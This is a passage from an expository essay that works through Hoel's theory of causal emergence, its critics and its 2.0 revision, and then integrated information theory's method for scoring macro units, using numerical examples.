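The same calculation works for grouping time steps. In the pair of units that respond to a burst of two spikes with a burst of their own, recording only the bursts reduces the number of states from 16 to four but raises effectiveness from 0.34 to 1. The paper reports a gain of 0.62 bits over the two-step micro model. This is the fair comparison, because a one-step model does not capture the mechanism at all.

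The largest gain in the paper comes from grouping in both space and time. Nine neuron-like units form three groups of three, and each unit fires spontaneously about half the time. If a whole group stays silent for two steps, it remains silent for the next two unless another group sends it a burst. When Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi describe each group over two steps as "inhibited", "receptive" or "bursting", EI rises from 0.59 to 3.51 bits and effectiveness from 0.033 to 0.74.

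These examples prove that EI can peak at a coarse scale. They give little evidence of how often it does, because the researchers designed the networks to show such a peak and acknowledge that an exhaustive search is not feasible for complex physical or biological systems.

### Where the extra information comes from

In his 2017 blog post *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, Scott Aaronson went through a version of the eight-state example with no randomness. States 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. The micro EI is again 0.54 bits, this time because of degeneracy, and the two-state model again has 1 bit.

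Aaronson calls the gain a "normalization issue". The micro score gives all eight states equal probability, so A has probability 7/8 and B has 1/8, but the macro score gives A and B probability 1/2 each. In his view, a fair comparison would get the macro probabilities by summing the micro ones, and then the gain disappears.

The original version of the example gives the same result. With A at 7/8 and B at 1/8, the macro model's EI is the entropy of those odds, 0.54 bits. One can also match the distributions by giving the micro model the macro model's usual even odds on A and B. The eighth state then has probability 1/2 and each of the others has 1/14. *H*(next) is 2.40 bits and *H*(next | present) is 1.40 bits, so the micro model's EI is 1 bit.

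| Probability of setting each state | Micro score (bits) | Macro score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 for every micro state, at both scales | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 1/2 for A and 1/2 for B, at both scales | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform at each scale separately (Hoel's rule) | 0.54 | 1 |

(The mixed distributions in the table are strictly mutual information rather than EI, because EI requires uniform odds.)

The data processing inequality implies that grouping states can never increase mutual information if both scales share a distribution, because the micro state determines the macro state and so is at least as informative. All causal emergence, as EI measures it, therefore depends on changing the intervention distribution between scales. Groups of equal size can never show causal emergence, because a uniform distribution over the micro states then gives a uniform distribution over the groups. The 2013 networks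 can show it because their groups differ in size, with "both on" covering one state of a pair and "not both on" covering three.

Hoel and his colleagues state openly in their 2013 paper that they impose a uniform distribution independently at each level, and that this is what ultimately allows the macro EI to exceed the micro EI. *Emergence as the conversion of information* accepts that total mutual information can't increase at a coarser scale. It argues that grouping converts information from one type to another, and that causal emergence is a gain in the causally relevant type. That description is consistent with the mathematics, but it will persuade only someone who already agrees that uniform interventions at each scale identify what is causally relevant.

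Because the rule fixes the odds for every case, two analysts who start from the same micro model will calculate the same EI for every grouping. But the rule is a convention, and nothing in the eight-state TPM requires it. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey by Bing Yuan and colleagues, notes that there is no empirical basis for preferring the uniform distribution to others.

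### Interventions that mix different causes

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, also object to how Hoel's method treats the micro states within a group. The method defines a macro intervention as an average over micro interventions, but the micro states in a group may have quite different effects, which would make setting the macro state ambiguous. Researchers on causal inference often illustrate this problem with total cholesterol, as *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* does. A medium total can consist of a little HDL and a lot of LDL, or of medium amounts of both. HDL protects against heart disease and LDL promotes it, so setting total cholesterol to medium has no definite effect unless the amounts of each are specified.

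Averaging over the micro states with equal weights produces a definite number, but Eberhardt and Lee regard the weights as arbitrary. They attribute the problem to these averaging steps and to a uniform distribution that is "extraneous to the system under investigation".

For example, suppose a system has four states. States 1 and 2 each lead to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and state 4 stays put. State 3 behaves like 1 and 2 with probability 0.7 and leads to 4 with probability 0.3. The micro EI is 0.69 bits. Grouping the first three states gives a macro EI of 0.76 bits, so this counts as causal emergence. According to the macro TPM, setting the system to the group leads to state 4 with probability 0.1, but the probability is 0 from states 1 and 2 and 0.3 from state 3. The macro EI would be 0.49 bits if every intervention on the group used state 3, and 1 bit if none did.

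In comments published by the journal, a reviewer of Eberhardt and Lee's paper was not convinced that ambiguity is a problem. The reviewer argued that if HDL and LDL cancel each other out, lumping them together should reduce causal power, so the search should reject that grouping. This is often true, but the four-state example shows that a grouping can mix different causes and still score higher than the micro model.

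Eberhardt and Lee also object that the order of operations matters. Grouping the states and then skipping an intermediate time step may give a different result from skipping the step and then grouping. This happens in the four-state cycle from the previous section if the analyst groups 1 with 2 and 3 with 4.

Both complaints apply only to groupings that are not dynamically consistent, because in a consistent grouping neither the weights nor the order makes any difference. The eight-state example is consistent, so neither applies to it, though Aaronson's complaint does. An analyst could answer both of Eberhardt and Lee's complaints by discarding inconsistent groupings, as *Causal Emergence 2.0* does. Their point about the extraneous distribution would remain, because the analyst would still set the odds between groups.

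### Whether the gain is causal or emergent

The philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, accepts the calculations and asks what they measure. He published a later version in 2021 with the subtitle *Neither causal nor emergent?*

EI belongs to the interventionist tradition, in which *X* causes *Y* if intervening on *X* would change *Y*. Dewhurst reads this tradition as an account of how scientists explain and control things. People who hope for emergence in the mind usually want something stronger, namely a mental state with a causal power that its physical parts lack. A higher EI means that interventions at the coarse scale have more predictable results, given the groups the analyst has chosen, but it doesn't imply that anything has gained a new power.

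Dewhurst adds that interventions at the coarse scale are "fat-handed", meaning they change more than their target. Setting the eight-state system to A always also sets it to one of the seven micro states. The causal process that follows at the macro scale always accompanies one at the micro scale, and the two interventions are physically the same event. If causal power really increased at the coarse scale, he argues, something at the fine scale ought to change as well, but only the description has changed.

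Dewhurst's conclusion is milder than his subtitle. He thinks Hoel has found a useful way to identify what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls real patterns, regularities that allow a more efficient description of a system than listing every detail. Whether such a pattern exists can be an objective matter. Dewhurst also allows that if causation is nothing more than such informational relations, EI might measure genuine higher-level causation in a modest sense. His objection is therefore strongest against the 2013 paper's use of EI, in which macro causes exclude micro ones when the macro scale has higher EI. A better description of a process at the macro scale is no reason to deny that the process also happens at a finer scale.

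### Hoel's replies

Hoel's main reply to Aaronson is that each scale has its own experiment. A researcher testing whether a switch controls a bulb flips the switch up and down at random, without first counting the arrangements of atoms that qualify as "up". That count would matter if the macro odds had to come from uniform micro odds. If "up" corresponded to nine times as many arrangements as "down", the researcher would set the switch up 90% of the time, and a perfectly reliable switch would score 0.47 bits instead of 1. Hoel considers this absurd because the strength of the relation between switch and bulb would depend on facts irrelevant to it.

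Hoel seems right that summing up a uniform micro distribution is a poor way to score a macro relation. But the light switch example does not answer the other way of matching the distributions, in which the micro model gets the macro model's odds and both score 1 bit. Hoel replies that this treats the micro model as if it were a macro model, since the odds already depend on how the states are grouped. That is also true, but it shows only that the two EI scores come from different experiments. It doesn't show that the difference between the scores is a difference in causal work, and a reductionist can accept the result of each experiment without conceding anything.

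The comparison with randomised trials also fails to justify Hoel's choice of uniform odds, although it does justify intervening on a system instead of watching it. Randomisation matters because it breaks the link between a treatment and other influences on the outcome. It does this just as well when two thirds of the patients receive the treatment as when half do. Unequal odds would give the same conditional probabilities, and therefore the same TPM, but a different number of bits.

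Hoel thinks Aaronson's proposal fails most obviously when a macro model omits part of the system. Suppose the micro model contains A, B, C and D, and the macro model leaves out D. Matching the interventions would mean leaving D out of the micro model too, and then there would be nothing to compare. Hoel is right about this consequence, but Aaronson could welcome it. In one of Hoel's examples, six of eight states lead at random to any of the eight, and the other two each lead back to themselves. The full model has 0.63 bits, and a model containing only the two fixed states has 1 bit. The score rises because the smaller model omits the states that lowered it.

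In his most interesting reply, Hoel compares coarse-graining with error correction. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a noisy communication channel has a capacity, a maximum rate at which it can carry information reliably, and that reaching it depends on how the sender uses the inputs. Hoel treats a TPM as a channel from present states to next states, and a macro model as a code for it. In a simple four-state system, each of three states leads at random to any of the three, and the fourth always leads to itself. A sender who uses every state as a separate symbol tries to send 2 bits per step, but only 0.81 get through. If the sender uses the first three states as one symbol and the fourth as another, each step carries 1 bit without error, so a 12-bit message takes twelve steps instead of six but arrives intact.

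The analogy explains well why EI can rise when a model becomes coarser, since Shannon showed that sending more symbols does not always send more information. But the micro channel's capacity is the highest mutual information that any distribution over the micro states can achieve, and no macro model can exceed it. For the system with six random and two fixed states, the capacity is about 1.25 bits. Omitting the random states gives 1 bit, and grouping them into one gives 1.21. Coarse models therefore get closer to a limit that the micro TPM already sets, which fits Aaronson's view at least as well as Hoel's.

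A code also needs someone to choose the inputs, and a brain or a chip running by itself has no sender. Hoel suggests that nature may act as the sender by driving some systems with regularities that match a uniform distribution at a particular scale. Aaronson replies that unknown influences could produce many other distributions just as easily. To settle this for a given system, one would have to measure what drives it, and the score would then depend on the system's surroundings as well as its TPM. The reviewer who defended Hoel on ambiguity sees nothing wrong with using incompatible interventions at the two scales, but thinks this restricts the measure to questions about a mechanism in the abstract, as opposed to what the system is actually doing.

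Hoel says the strongest objection is instead that nobody has proved EI to be the unique or best measure of causation. But *Consilience in Causation* reports that causal emergence also appears in other measures, and Hoel's 2025 revision of the theory no longer relies on EI to detect it.

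## Finding every scale that contributes to a system's causal workings

Searching for the highest EI selects a single scale, even for systems such as computers, which people usefully describe at several scales, including logic gates, machine code and the operating system. In *I figured out how to engineer emergence* (2025), an essay for general readers, Hoel attributes this feature of the 2013 theory to habit. He, Tononi and Albantakis were used to working on IIT, which requires a single dominant scale, and they carried that requirement over to causal emergence, which doesn't need it.

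Causal emergence 2.0, Hoel's revision of the theory, instead identifies every scale that adds something to a system's causal workings. In October 2025, Jansma and Hoel extended it from a single sequence of scales to all scales at once. In both versions, the micro model keeps its causal power and coarser scales add to it, so Dewhurst's complaint about macro causes excluding micro ones no longer applies. He could still ask whether a better description adds any causal power.

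### A score without the size term

The new score is called CP, short for "causal primitives":

CP = determinism + (1 − degeneracy) − 1

CP is determinism minus degeneracy, the same quantity as effectiveness in the older theory, and runs from 0 to 1. Hoel dropped EI's size term because a coarser model can lose EI merely by having fewer states, which makes it hard to track how causation changes across scales.

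The primitives are sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is the probability of an effect given its cause, and necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect when something other than that cause occurs. Hoel treats determinism and the inverse of degeneracy as their counterparts in information theory, and calculates CP with either pair. *Consilience in Causation* points out that the first version, sufficiency plus necessity minus 1, is a measure the philosopher Ellery Eells had already proposed for how far a cause raises the probability of its effect. Jansma and Hoel use determinism and degeneracy, and "CP" without qualification means that version below.

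One of their examples has six states and a CP of 0.63 at the micro scale. One way of grouping the states raises CP to 0.84, but another lowers it to 0.13 because its TPM is mostly noise.

### Crediting a scale only with what it adds

A coarse scale can have a high CP just because a finer one already did. To identify what each scale adds, Jansma and Hoel arrange all the partitions of a system's states in a lattice, with the micro model at the bottom and the partition that puts every state in one group at the top. One scale is below another if merging some of its groups produces the other. With three states, (1)(2)(3) is below (12)(3), which is below (123). Neither (12)(3) nor (13)(2) is below the other.

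Hoel's original version followed one path up the lattice, such as (1)(2)(3)(4) → (12)(3)(4) → (123)(4), and credited each step with the change in CP since the previous step. An analyst with no reason to prefer a particular path was to end it at the scale with the highest CP, choosing the one with the most states in a tie, and to take the longest route there. Jansma and Hoel replaced this with a comparison against everything below:

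ΔCP(scale) = CP(scale) − highest CP of any scale below it

A scale contributes if its ΔCP is positive. The micro model has nothing below it, so all of its CP counts as its contribution. In one five-state system, five of the 52 possible scales contribute: the micro model and four coarser ones. Jansma and Hoel call the set of contributing scales the system's emergent hierarchy.

The rule gives a less tidy result for the earlier system with seven scrambling states and one fixed state. Suppose an analyst merges the scrambling states a few at a time and leaves the fixed state alone. With even odds at each scale, CP depends only on how many groups remain:

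| Groups remaining | CP | ΔCP |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (micro model) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.42 |

Every row below the first has a positive ΔCP, whichever scrambling states the analyst merges. There are 877 ways to partition seven states, so at least 877 of this system's 4,140 scales contribute. This is hard to reconcile with Hoel's statement that only a slim minority of scales are causally relevant. The seven states behave identically, so there is no reason to group 1, 2 and 3 rather than 2, 5 and 6. Most people would say the system has one interesting macro scale.

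The credits also don't add up to a sensible total across the lattice. Along a single path they sum to the final CP, which is 1 here, but the lattice's 877 credits sum to about 67. Hoel's essay compares the procedure to cutting up a pie fairly, which is true only along a single path. Jansma and Hoel mention a rule that would preserve the total as a possible future improvement.

### The shapes of emergent hierarchies

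Hoel uses the credits along a path to define emergent complexity, a measure of how evenly the gains are spread. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the total gain that comes from step *i*, leaving out the micro model, then:

emergent complexity = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Emergent complexity is 0 when one step supplies the whole gain and highest when all steps supply equal amounts. Hoel compares two eight-state systems, each with two natural groups of four. In the first, the members of each group behave identically, and the largest contribution comes at the end of the path, where the two groups are complete. He calls such a system top-heavy, and its emergent complexity is 1.67 bits. In the second, one member of each group behaves differently from the other three, so more of the gain comes from intermediate scales and emergent complexity rises to 2.56 bits.

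Jansma and Hoel average this quantity over many paths. They also add a measure of how much the credits differ among scales with the same number of groups. This measure partly addresses the problem of the seven scrambling states. Their many interchangeable scales would score low on it, so the hierarchy would count as less complex, although the scales would still count as contributing.

They then applied both measures to networks grown one node at a time, treating each node as a state and each connection as a possible transition. A parameter, α, controlled how much a node's existing connections raised its chance of gaining new ones. When α was low, the contributing scales clustered near the micro model. When it was well above 1, the networks became top-heavy. The combined complexity peaked near α = 1, the value that produces scale-free networks, in which a few nodes have very many connections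 and most have few.

Jansma and Hoel can also use noisy cycles to build systems with only one contributing scale above the micro model. Suppose a system has three states that form a cycle, where it stays put with probability 0.2 and moves to the next state with probability 0.8. It also has four other states that it never leaves once it is in them. CP is 0.89 at the micro scale. Merging two of the three cycling states lowers CP to 0.88, because an observer of the merged group can't tell whether the system is about to leave. Merging all three raises CP to 1. This is the only coarser scale that adds anything, out of 877 possible scales.

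### Whether emergence still depends on the interventions

The main objection to the older theory was that EI could rise at a coarse scale only if the analyst changed the intervention distribution between scales. Hoel still recommends giving every intervention equal probability at each scale, but says the new theory can detect emergence without this choice. Jansma and Hoel make the stronger claim that the mere existence of emergence does not depend on any specific assumption about the distribution.

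Part of the evidence comes from *Consilience in Causation*, in which Renzo Comolatti and Hoel tested a dozen measures of causation on a system of 16 states. The states form two groups of eight, and each state always leads to some state in the other group. They tried three intervention distributions: even odds, the odds with which the system visits each state in the long run, and even odds over states close to the present one. Every measure showed some causal emergence except, on average, EI with the long-run odds, which is ordinary mutual information and so can never increase when states are grouped. Comolatti and Hoel reply that mutual information is not a proper measure of causation. But CP with the same odds is that mutual information divided by log₂ *n*, so this version of CP shows causal emergence only because of the division.

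Hoel's own demonstration uses eight states in two blocks of four, where each state leads at random to any of the four in its block. The micro model and the two-block model both have 1 bit of EI, so there is no emergence under the older theory. But CP rises from 0.33 in the micro model to 1 in the two-block model. Because the blocks are equal in size, the distribution doesn't have to change between scales. As Hoel makes each state more likely to lead back to itself, the gain in CP shrinks, and it disappears when every state leads only to itself.

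The system with seven scrambling states is a harder test because its groups are unequal. If each macrostate's probability is the sum of its microstates' probabilities, as Aaronson proposed, the macro model is still perfectly deterministic, but its degeneracy is now 0.46, so its CP is 0.54. That is higher than the micro model's CP of 0.18, but the gain falls from 0.82 to 0.36.

It remains because each score divides the mutual information by log₂ *n*. With these odds, both models have 0.54 bits of mutual information, but the micro score divides this by log₂ 8, or 3, and the macro score by log₂ 2, or 1. In general, when the odds are inherited, CP rises only if grouping reduces log₂ *n* by a larger factor than it reduces the mutual information.

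That condition can fail. Take a system with four states in which state 4 never changes. States 1, 2 and 3 each stay put with probability 0.98 and move to each of the other two with probability 0.01. Grouping those three raises CP if the analyst sets the macro states equally often, but lowers it if the macro odds are inherited:

| System | Micro CP | Macro CP, even odds | Macro CP, inherited odds |
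|---|---|---|---|
| Seven scrambling states, one fixed | 0.18 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Three nearly fixed states, one fixed | 0.94 | 1 | 0.81 |

With inherited odds, none of the other groupings of the four-state system has a higher CP than the micro model either. So whether this system has any causal emergence depends on the intervention distribution. The claim of independence is right in the sense Hoel's essay gives it, that one can find examples of emergence under many distributions, but the same system need not show emergence under all of them.

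Calculating CP from sufficiency and necessity works better here. With only two macro states, the alternative to one is always the other, so their odds don't matter. The two-group model scores 1 under either set of odds, against 0.96 for the micro model. Analysts who want a result that doesn't depend on the distribution have some reason to prefer this version, though the two versions can lead to different conclusions about whether emergence exists.

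### Whether the division is justified

There is a good case for dividing by log₂ *n*, because without the division, a model with more states has an advantage whatever its causal relations are like. An analyst comparing scales may also want to know how reliable the relations are at each, and CP measures this as the fraction of the available information that gets through from one step to the next. Engineers routinely rate communication channels in a similar way.

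But CP is a fraction, so it can rise because its denominator has shrunk. Late in Hoel's demonstration, each state stays put with probability 0.97 and moves to each of the other three states in its block with probability 0.01. The micro model has 2.76 bits of EI and a CP of 0.92, while the two-block model has 1 bit and a CP of 1. Under the new theory the coarse scale contributes, even though it loses nearly two thirds of the information that setting the system's state gives about the next state. Someone controlling the system would usually accept slightly less reliability to keep that information.

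The division also makes the micro score sensitive to how many states the analyst lists. If each block had 512 interchangeable states instead of four, the system would still have 1 bit of EI at both scales, but the micro CP would fall from 0.33 to 0.1 and the gain would rise from 0.67 to 0.9. Hoel speculates that any system that is large enough and has enough structure may have a scale at which CP is close to 1. If so, a high CP at a coarse scale would do little to distinguish one such system from another.

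Hoel could reply that the gain doesn't come only from the logarithm. In the system with seven scrambling states, the version based on sufficiency and necessity doesn't divide by anything, and it still rises from 0.14 to 1. This is a fair reply, but sufficiency has a similar problem. Setting the system to state 3 makes state 5 follow with probability 1/7, and makes *some* scrambling state follow with probability 1. The first effect is less probable because it is more specific. The micro TPM gives both probabilities, the second as the sum of seven entries in the row for state 3. So the macro model assigns a higher probability to a less specific effect, and a reductionist can accept this without accepting that the macro scale does causal work of its own.

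CP therefore seems a reasonable measure of how cleanly a description captures a system's causal relations. The theory also requires ΔCP to measure an irreducible contribution to causation, and it is much less clear that it does.

### Groupings that mix different causes

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel tests a grouping by starting the system in every possible state, running the micro and macro models for five steps, and discarding the grouping if their predictions differ at any step. Jansma and Hoel dropped this check. They report that it made no significant difference to their results, but do not show the data.

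Dropping it brings back the ambiguous interventions that Eberhardt and Lee criticised in *Causal Emergence*. In the earlier four-state example, only one of the three grouped states can lead to state 4. Grouping them raises CP from 0.34 to 0.76, and the extended theory would give this scale a ΔCP of 0.28.

Published criticism still mostly concerns the 2013 theory, but some of it bears on this choice. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) treats causal emergence as a special case of a broader mathematical framework. It counts a rise in EI as emergence only if a suitable structure-preserving map turns the micro dynamics into the macro dynamics. It also notes that later researchers have required macro states to predict micro states to a set accuracy, in addition to having maximal EI. Hoel's original check partly meets the first requirement, but the extended theory no longer includes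 that check.

### What follows for consciousness

If several scales contribute to a brain's causal workings, CP by itself doesn't identify one of them as the scale of consciousness. Even the systems built to have a single emergent scale have two contributing scales, because the micro model's own CP always counts as a contribution.

To choose a single scale, an analyst can add a rule. Hoel suggests either taking the scale with the highest CP and, in a tie, the most states, or bringing back the size term. These rules can select different scales. In the system with a three-state cycle, the scale that merges the cycle has the highest CP, but the micro model has higher EI (2.50 bits against 2.32) and larger credit (0.89 against 0.11). Causal emergence 2.0 does not imply that consciousness accompanies any of these quantities. The reason for selecting a single maximum in IIT is its exclusion postulate,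 which causal emergence 2.0 does not use.

Hoel and Jansma make the weaker proposal that human freedom and autonomy require the scale of psychology, or of the brain activity that accompanies consciousness, to belong to the hierarchy and add significantly to its total. They want designers of brain implants to preserve that contribution. In *Now published* (2025), a post announcing the preprint, Hoel goes further and suggests that free will requires a relatively top-heavy system in which psychological states dominate. Both proposals assume that someone has already identified the psychological scale by other means. The theory would then measure how much that scale contributes.

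Nobody is close to making that measurement. The method requires a complete and accurate TPM, and the largest systems that Jansma and Hoel analysed had 40 states, fewer than the 64 states of six on-off neurons. Even those systems were too large to search exhaustively, so Jansma and Hoel used an algorithm that repeatedly merges whichever groups give the highest CP and explores several sequences of merges.

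*Causal Emergence 2.0* proposes a faster method based on singular value decomposition, a standard technique that breaks a table of numbers into independent patterns and gives each one a strength. Patterns stronger than average serve only as proxies for contributing scales. For the system with seven scrambling states, there is one such pattern, which matches intuition much better than 877 contributing scales do. Hoel presents the method as one of several possible proposals.

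The TPMs in this work also describe states of the whole system without specifying which physical parts produce them. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that systems with different mechanisms can have the same TPM. A contributing scale is therefore a way of grouping states and need not correspond to neurons, minicolumns or any other set of units in a brain.

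## Scoring scales by integrated information

IIT scores sets of physical units in their current state. EI and CP average over all of a system's states, so they stay the same as long as its TPM does, but system integrated information, φs, can change from one step to the next. φs also depends on how much difference cutting the system into parts makes, which neither EI nor CP takes into account.

*System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) introduced φs for systems of micro units. The April 2026 paper by Marshall and colleagues extends φs to macro units. Much of the extension concerns rules for which groups of micro units an analyst may treat as one unit, because without them arbitrary groups could score highly.

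### Scoring a single unit

A system of one unit is the easiest case because there is nothing to cut. In *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025) count all of such a system's intrinsic information as integrated information.

Intrinsic information has an effect side and a cause side. On the effect side, the analyst sets the system to its present state and looks at the probability of each possible next state. The analyst then compares that probability with *p̄*, its average when every present state is equally likely:

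intrinsic effect information = *p*(next | present) × log₂ [*p*(next | present) / *p̄*(next)]

The present state specifies the next state with the highest value as its effect. Effect information in Hoel's 2013 theory is the sum of these values over all next states, whereas IIT uses only the highest value because its information postulate requires one particular effect.

The logarithm measures how far the present state raises the probability of the effect. The probability multiplying it, which Albantakis and colleagues call selectivity, lowers the score when a system spreads its influence over several outcomes. For example, a unit that copies its own state without error has 1 ibit of intrinsic information. If a second unit that flips a fair coin at each step is added, the pair has two possible next states, each with a probability of 0.5, against an average of 0.25. The score falls to 0.5 ×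 log₂ 2 = 0.5 ibits, although the mutual information is still 1 bit.

The cause side has a similar formula:

intrinsic cause information = *p*(previous | present) × log₂ [*p*(present | previous) / *p̄*(present)]

The first probability runs backwards in time. The analyst calculates it with Bayes' rule, starting from equal odds on every previous state.

For a single unit, φs is the smaller of its cause and effect values. Albantakis and colleagues justify this by a principle of minimal existence, which holds that nothing exists more than the least it exists. Since IIT requires both a cause and an effect, a strong effect can't make up for a weak cause.

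Suppose a unit keeps its state from one step to the next with probability 0.9 and is now at 0. The average probability of 0 is 0.5, so the effect side is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.76 ibits. The cause side is the same because both states are equally likely to persist, so φs is also 0.76 ibits. A unit that always keeps its state has a φs of 1 ibit, the maximum for a single on–off unit, and a unit whose next state is a fair coin flip has a φs of 0.

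### Cutting a larger system

With two or more units, the analyst also has to find out how far the system works as a whole. To cut a connection, the analyst replaces its signal with noise, which means averaging over both states of the unit that sends it. The loss on the effect side has the same form as before, with the probability after the cut in place of the average:

integrated effect information = *p*(effect | present) × log₂ [*p*(effect | present) / *p*cut(effect | present)]

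The analyst does the same on the cause side and again keeps the smaller value.

Each cut can remove a part's inputs, its outputs or both. The direction matters because a unit might receive signals from the rest of the system without sending any back. Cutting both its inputs and its outputs would cause a loss, so the unit would seem to belong to the system, but cutting only its outputs makes no difference, so φs is 0.

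A system's score, φs, is the loss from its minimum partition, the cut with the smallest loss relative to the number of possible connections it severs. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues prove that this number is the largest loss the cut could cause. If losses were not divided by it, the search for the minimum partition would be biased towards splitting off single units. In a system of ten units, separating one unit from the other nine severs at most 18 connections, counting both directions, while splitting the system in half severs up to 50. The division is used only to find the minimum partition, and φs is the undivided loss.

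Weak links can reduce φs a great deal. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues compared three networks of four noisy units. φs was 48% of the intrinsic information in a symmetrical network with no obvious place to cut, 21% in a network of two tightly linked pairs with weak links between them, and 10% in a network of three tightly linked units with a fourth loosely attached.

Marshall and colleagues' 2026 paper gives a two-unit example, a pair of noisy AND units. Each unit comes on with probability 0.95 if both are on now, 0.06 if only its neighbour is on, and 0.05 otherwise. Both units are now off, so the probability that both stay off is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025. Cutting a unit's input from its neighbour changes its probability of staying off to the average of 0.95 (neighbour off) and 0.94 (neighbour on), which is 0.945. With both inputs cut, the probability that both units stay off is 0.945 × 0.945,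 or 0.893. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, log₂ (0.9025/0.893), is about 0.015.

Selectivity is 0.9025 on the effect side but 0.335 on the cause side, because three of the four previous states, all except "both on", would have been about equally likely to lead to the present one. The cause side therefore has the smaller value, so φs is 0.335 × 0.015, or 0.005.

Cutting only one of the two inputs causes exactly half the loss of cutting both and severs half as many connections. The loss per connection is therefore the same, and the two cuts tie for minimum partition. Albantakis and colleagues break such ties in favour of the larger total loss, which gives a φs of 0.005 instead of 0.0026. The tie exists only because the units are identical. If one of them were even slightly less sensitive to its neighbour, the one-way cut would be the only minimum and φs would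 fall by about half.

### Which groups can be units

The condition of being "maximally irreducible within" requires a macro unit's constituents, treated as a system of their own, to have a φs above 0 and higher than that of any other valid system the analyst could build from some or all of the same micro units, at the same time step or a finer one. Marshall and colleagues illustrate this by asking whether two vertical neighbours can form a macro unit in a square of four units, all off. A unit comes on with probability 0.05 when everything is off. That probability rises by 0.05 if the unit itself is on, and by a further 0.6 if its horizontal neighbour is on.

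If there are no vertical connections, each unit alone has a φs of 0.024, while each vertical pair has a φs of 0 and fails because its members don't influence each other. If a unit's probability of coming on rises by 0.01 when its vertical neighbour is on, the pair's φs is 0.005, which is still lower than a single unit's, so the pair fails again. If the vertical influence is 0.25 instead, the pair has a higher φs than either member and qualifies as a candidate, but a system of two such pairs would still need a higher φs than competing systems.

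The rule works well in this example, but it tests only relative strength and sets no minimum. The pair of noisy AND units also has a φs of 0.005, and it passes because each unit alone has a φs of 0. A single unit's φs is 0 because, with its neighbour off, it is equally likely to come on whether it is currently on or off.

This makes the result sensitive to very small influences. If each AND unit came on with probability 0.05 instead of 0.06 when only its neighbour was on, the pair's φs in this state would be 0 and the macro unit would be inadmissible. At 0.0501, it would qualify. The macro unit's own φs would be about 0.79 in either case, but the analyst could count it only in the second. Proponents of IIT can correctly reply that any cut-off between one thing and two has to fall somewhere, and that this one depends only on the system, but an experimenter could never measure probabilities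 finely enough to know which side of it a real pair of neurons was on.

The condition applies only to what is inside the unit. A larger or partly overlapping system may have a higher φs than the unit's constituents do, because IIT maximises the φs of the whole complex and uses units only as a means to that end. A complex, by contrast, must have a higher φs than every system that overlaps it, whether or not that system lies entirely inside it.

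### From the micro table to the macro table

The analyst then constructs a TPM for the macro units in the four steps outlined earlier: replacing with noise any route that would count a micro unit's causal power twice, calculating the probabilities of micro sequences, averaging over the background, and translating the result into macro states. The rule against double-counting applies only within one system, so two separate complexes can share the same background.

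The first step produces a different micro TPM for each macro unit. Suppose a system consists of two macro units, α and β. To work out what happens to α, the analyst keeps all the inputs to α's constituents, but has each constituent of β come on with its average probability over all states, whatever its inputs are. β's initial state can still affect α, but α can't send a signal through β and back to itself within a single macro step. To work out what happens to β, the analyst reverses the roles.

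The analyst averages over the background before translating to macro states, because the background has no macro units from the system's own perspective. After the translation, the calculation no longer uses the background or the details of what the macro units are made of. The analyst sets the macro units to each of their states equally often, even if those states cover different numbers of micro states, and calculates φs as for any other system.

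Whether a unit is admissible depends on the φs of the systems inside it, so the search works upwards from single micro units. Marshall and colleagues say the search must end because macro units can't overlap. For each unit, the analyst picks the mapping that gives the *system* the highest φs. The system with the highest φs of all is the first complex. The analyst then sets that complex's units aside and searches the rest for a second complex, and so on.

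Marshall, Grasso and colleagues carried out this last part, at the micro scale only, on a network of eight units. The network separated into three complexes: a single unit with a strong connection to itself (0.49), a ring of five (0.12) and a very noisy pair (0.06).

### The smallest macro complex

Grouping a single micro unit's time steps cannot increase its φs, because the noise from each step accumulates. The smallest case where grouping can increase φs therefore has two micro units and one time step. Marshall and colleagues use the pair of noisy AND units as their example.

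They tested all 14 mappings from the pair to one macro unit, α. Under the best one, α is on only when both units are on. This is the macro unit whose TPM appears earlier. It stays on with probability 0.9025 and stays off with probability 0.9972.

Both units are off now, so α is off. Over both of its states, the average probability that α is off next is (0.9972 + 0.0975)/2, or 0.5473. The logarithm is log₂ (0.9972/0.5473), which is 0.865, and it is the same on both sides because the present state, the specified cause and the specified effect are all "off". Only selectivity differs:

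| Side | Selectivity | Logarithm | Intrinsic information (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | 0.997 | 0.865 | 0.863 |
| Cause | 0.997/(0.997 + 0.0975) = 0.911 | 0.865 | 0.788 |

The smaller side is the cause, so α has a φs of 0.788, against 0.005 for the two units. (Under the revised φs that Mayner and colleagues propose in the same 2025 preprint, the pair wins instead.)

The choice of mapping makes a large difference. Here are the scores that the same calculation gives for four of the 14:

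| α is on when | φs |
|---|---|
| Both units are on | 0.788 |
| A is on, whatever B does | 0.25 |
| At least one unit is on | 0.16 |
| Exactly one unit is on | 0.004 |

The best mapping fits the way the units work. While A is off, B's state has little effect on A, because an AND unit needs both A and B to be on. Whether *both* are on has a large effect, and α preserves this distinction.

Grouping the pair into α raises intrinsic information more than fivefold, from 0.14 to 0.79 ibits, but this explains only part of the gain. The rest arises because the pair's minimum partition affects only 0.005 of its 0.14 ibits, while α is a single unit that the analyst can't cut, so all of its intrinsic information counts. A sceptic could fairly say that the comparison favours α from the start. The advantage is limited, though, because a single unit can't have more than 1 ibit, so merging everything into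 one unit scores lower than any system that exceeds 1 ibit.

Aaronson's objection to EI, that the macro model scores higher because the analyst changes the probabilities between scales, is weaker here. α is on in one of four micro states, but its on state gets half the weight. If its probabilities came from the micro states, 3/4 for off and 1/4 for on, its φs would be 0.36, less than half the published score but still far above 0.005.

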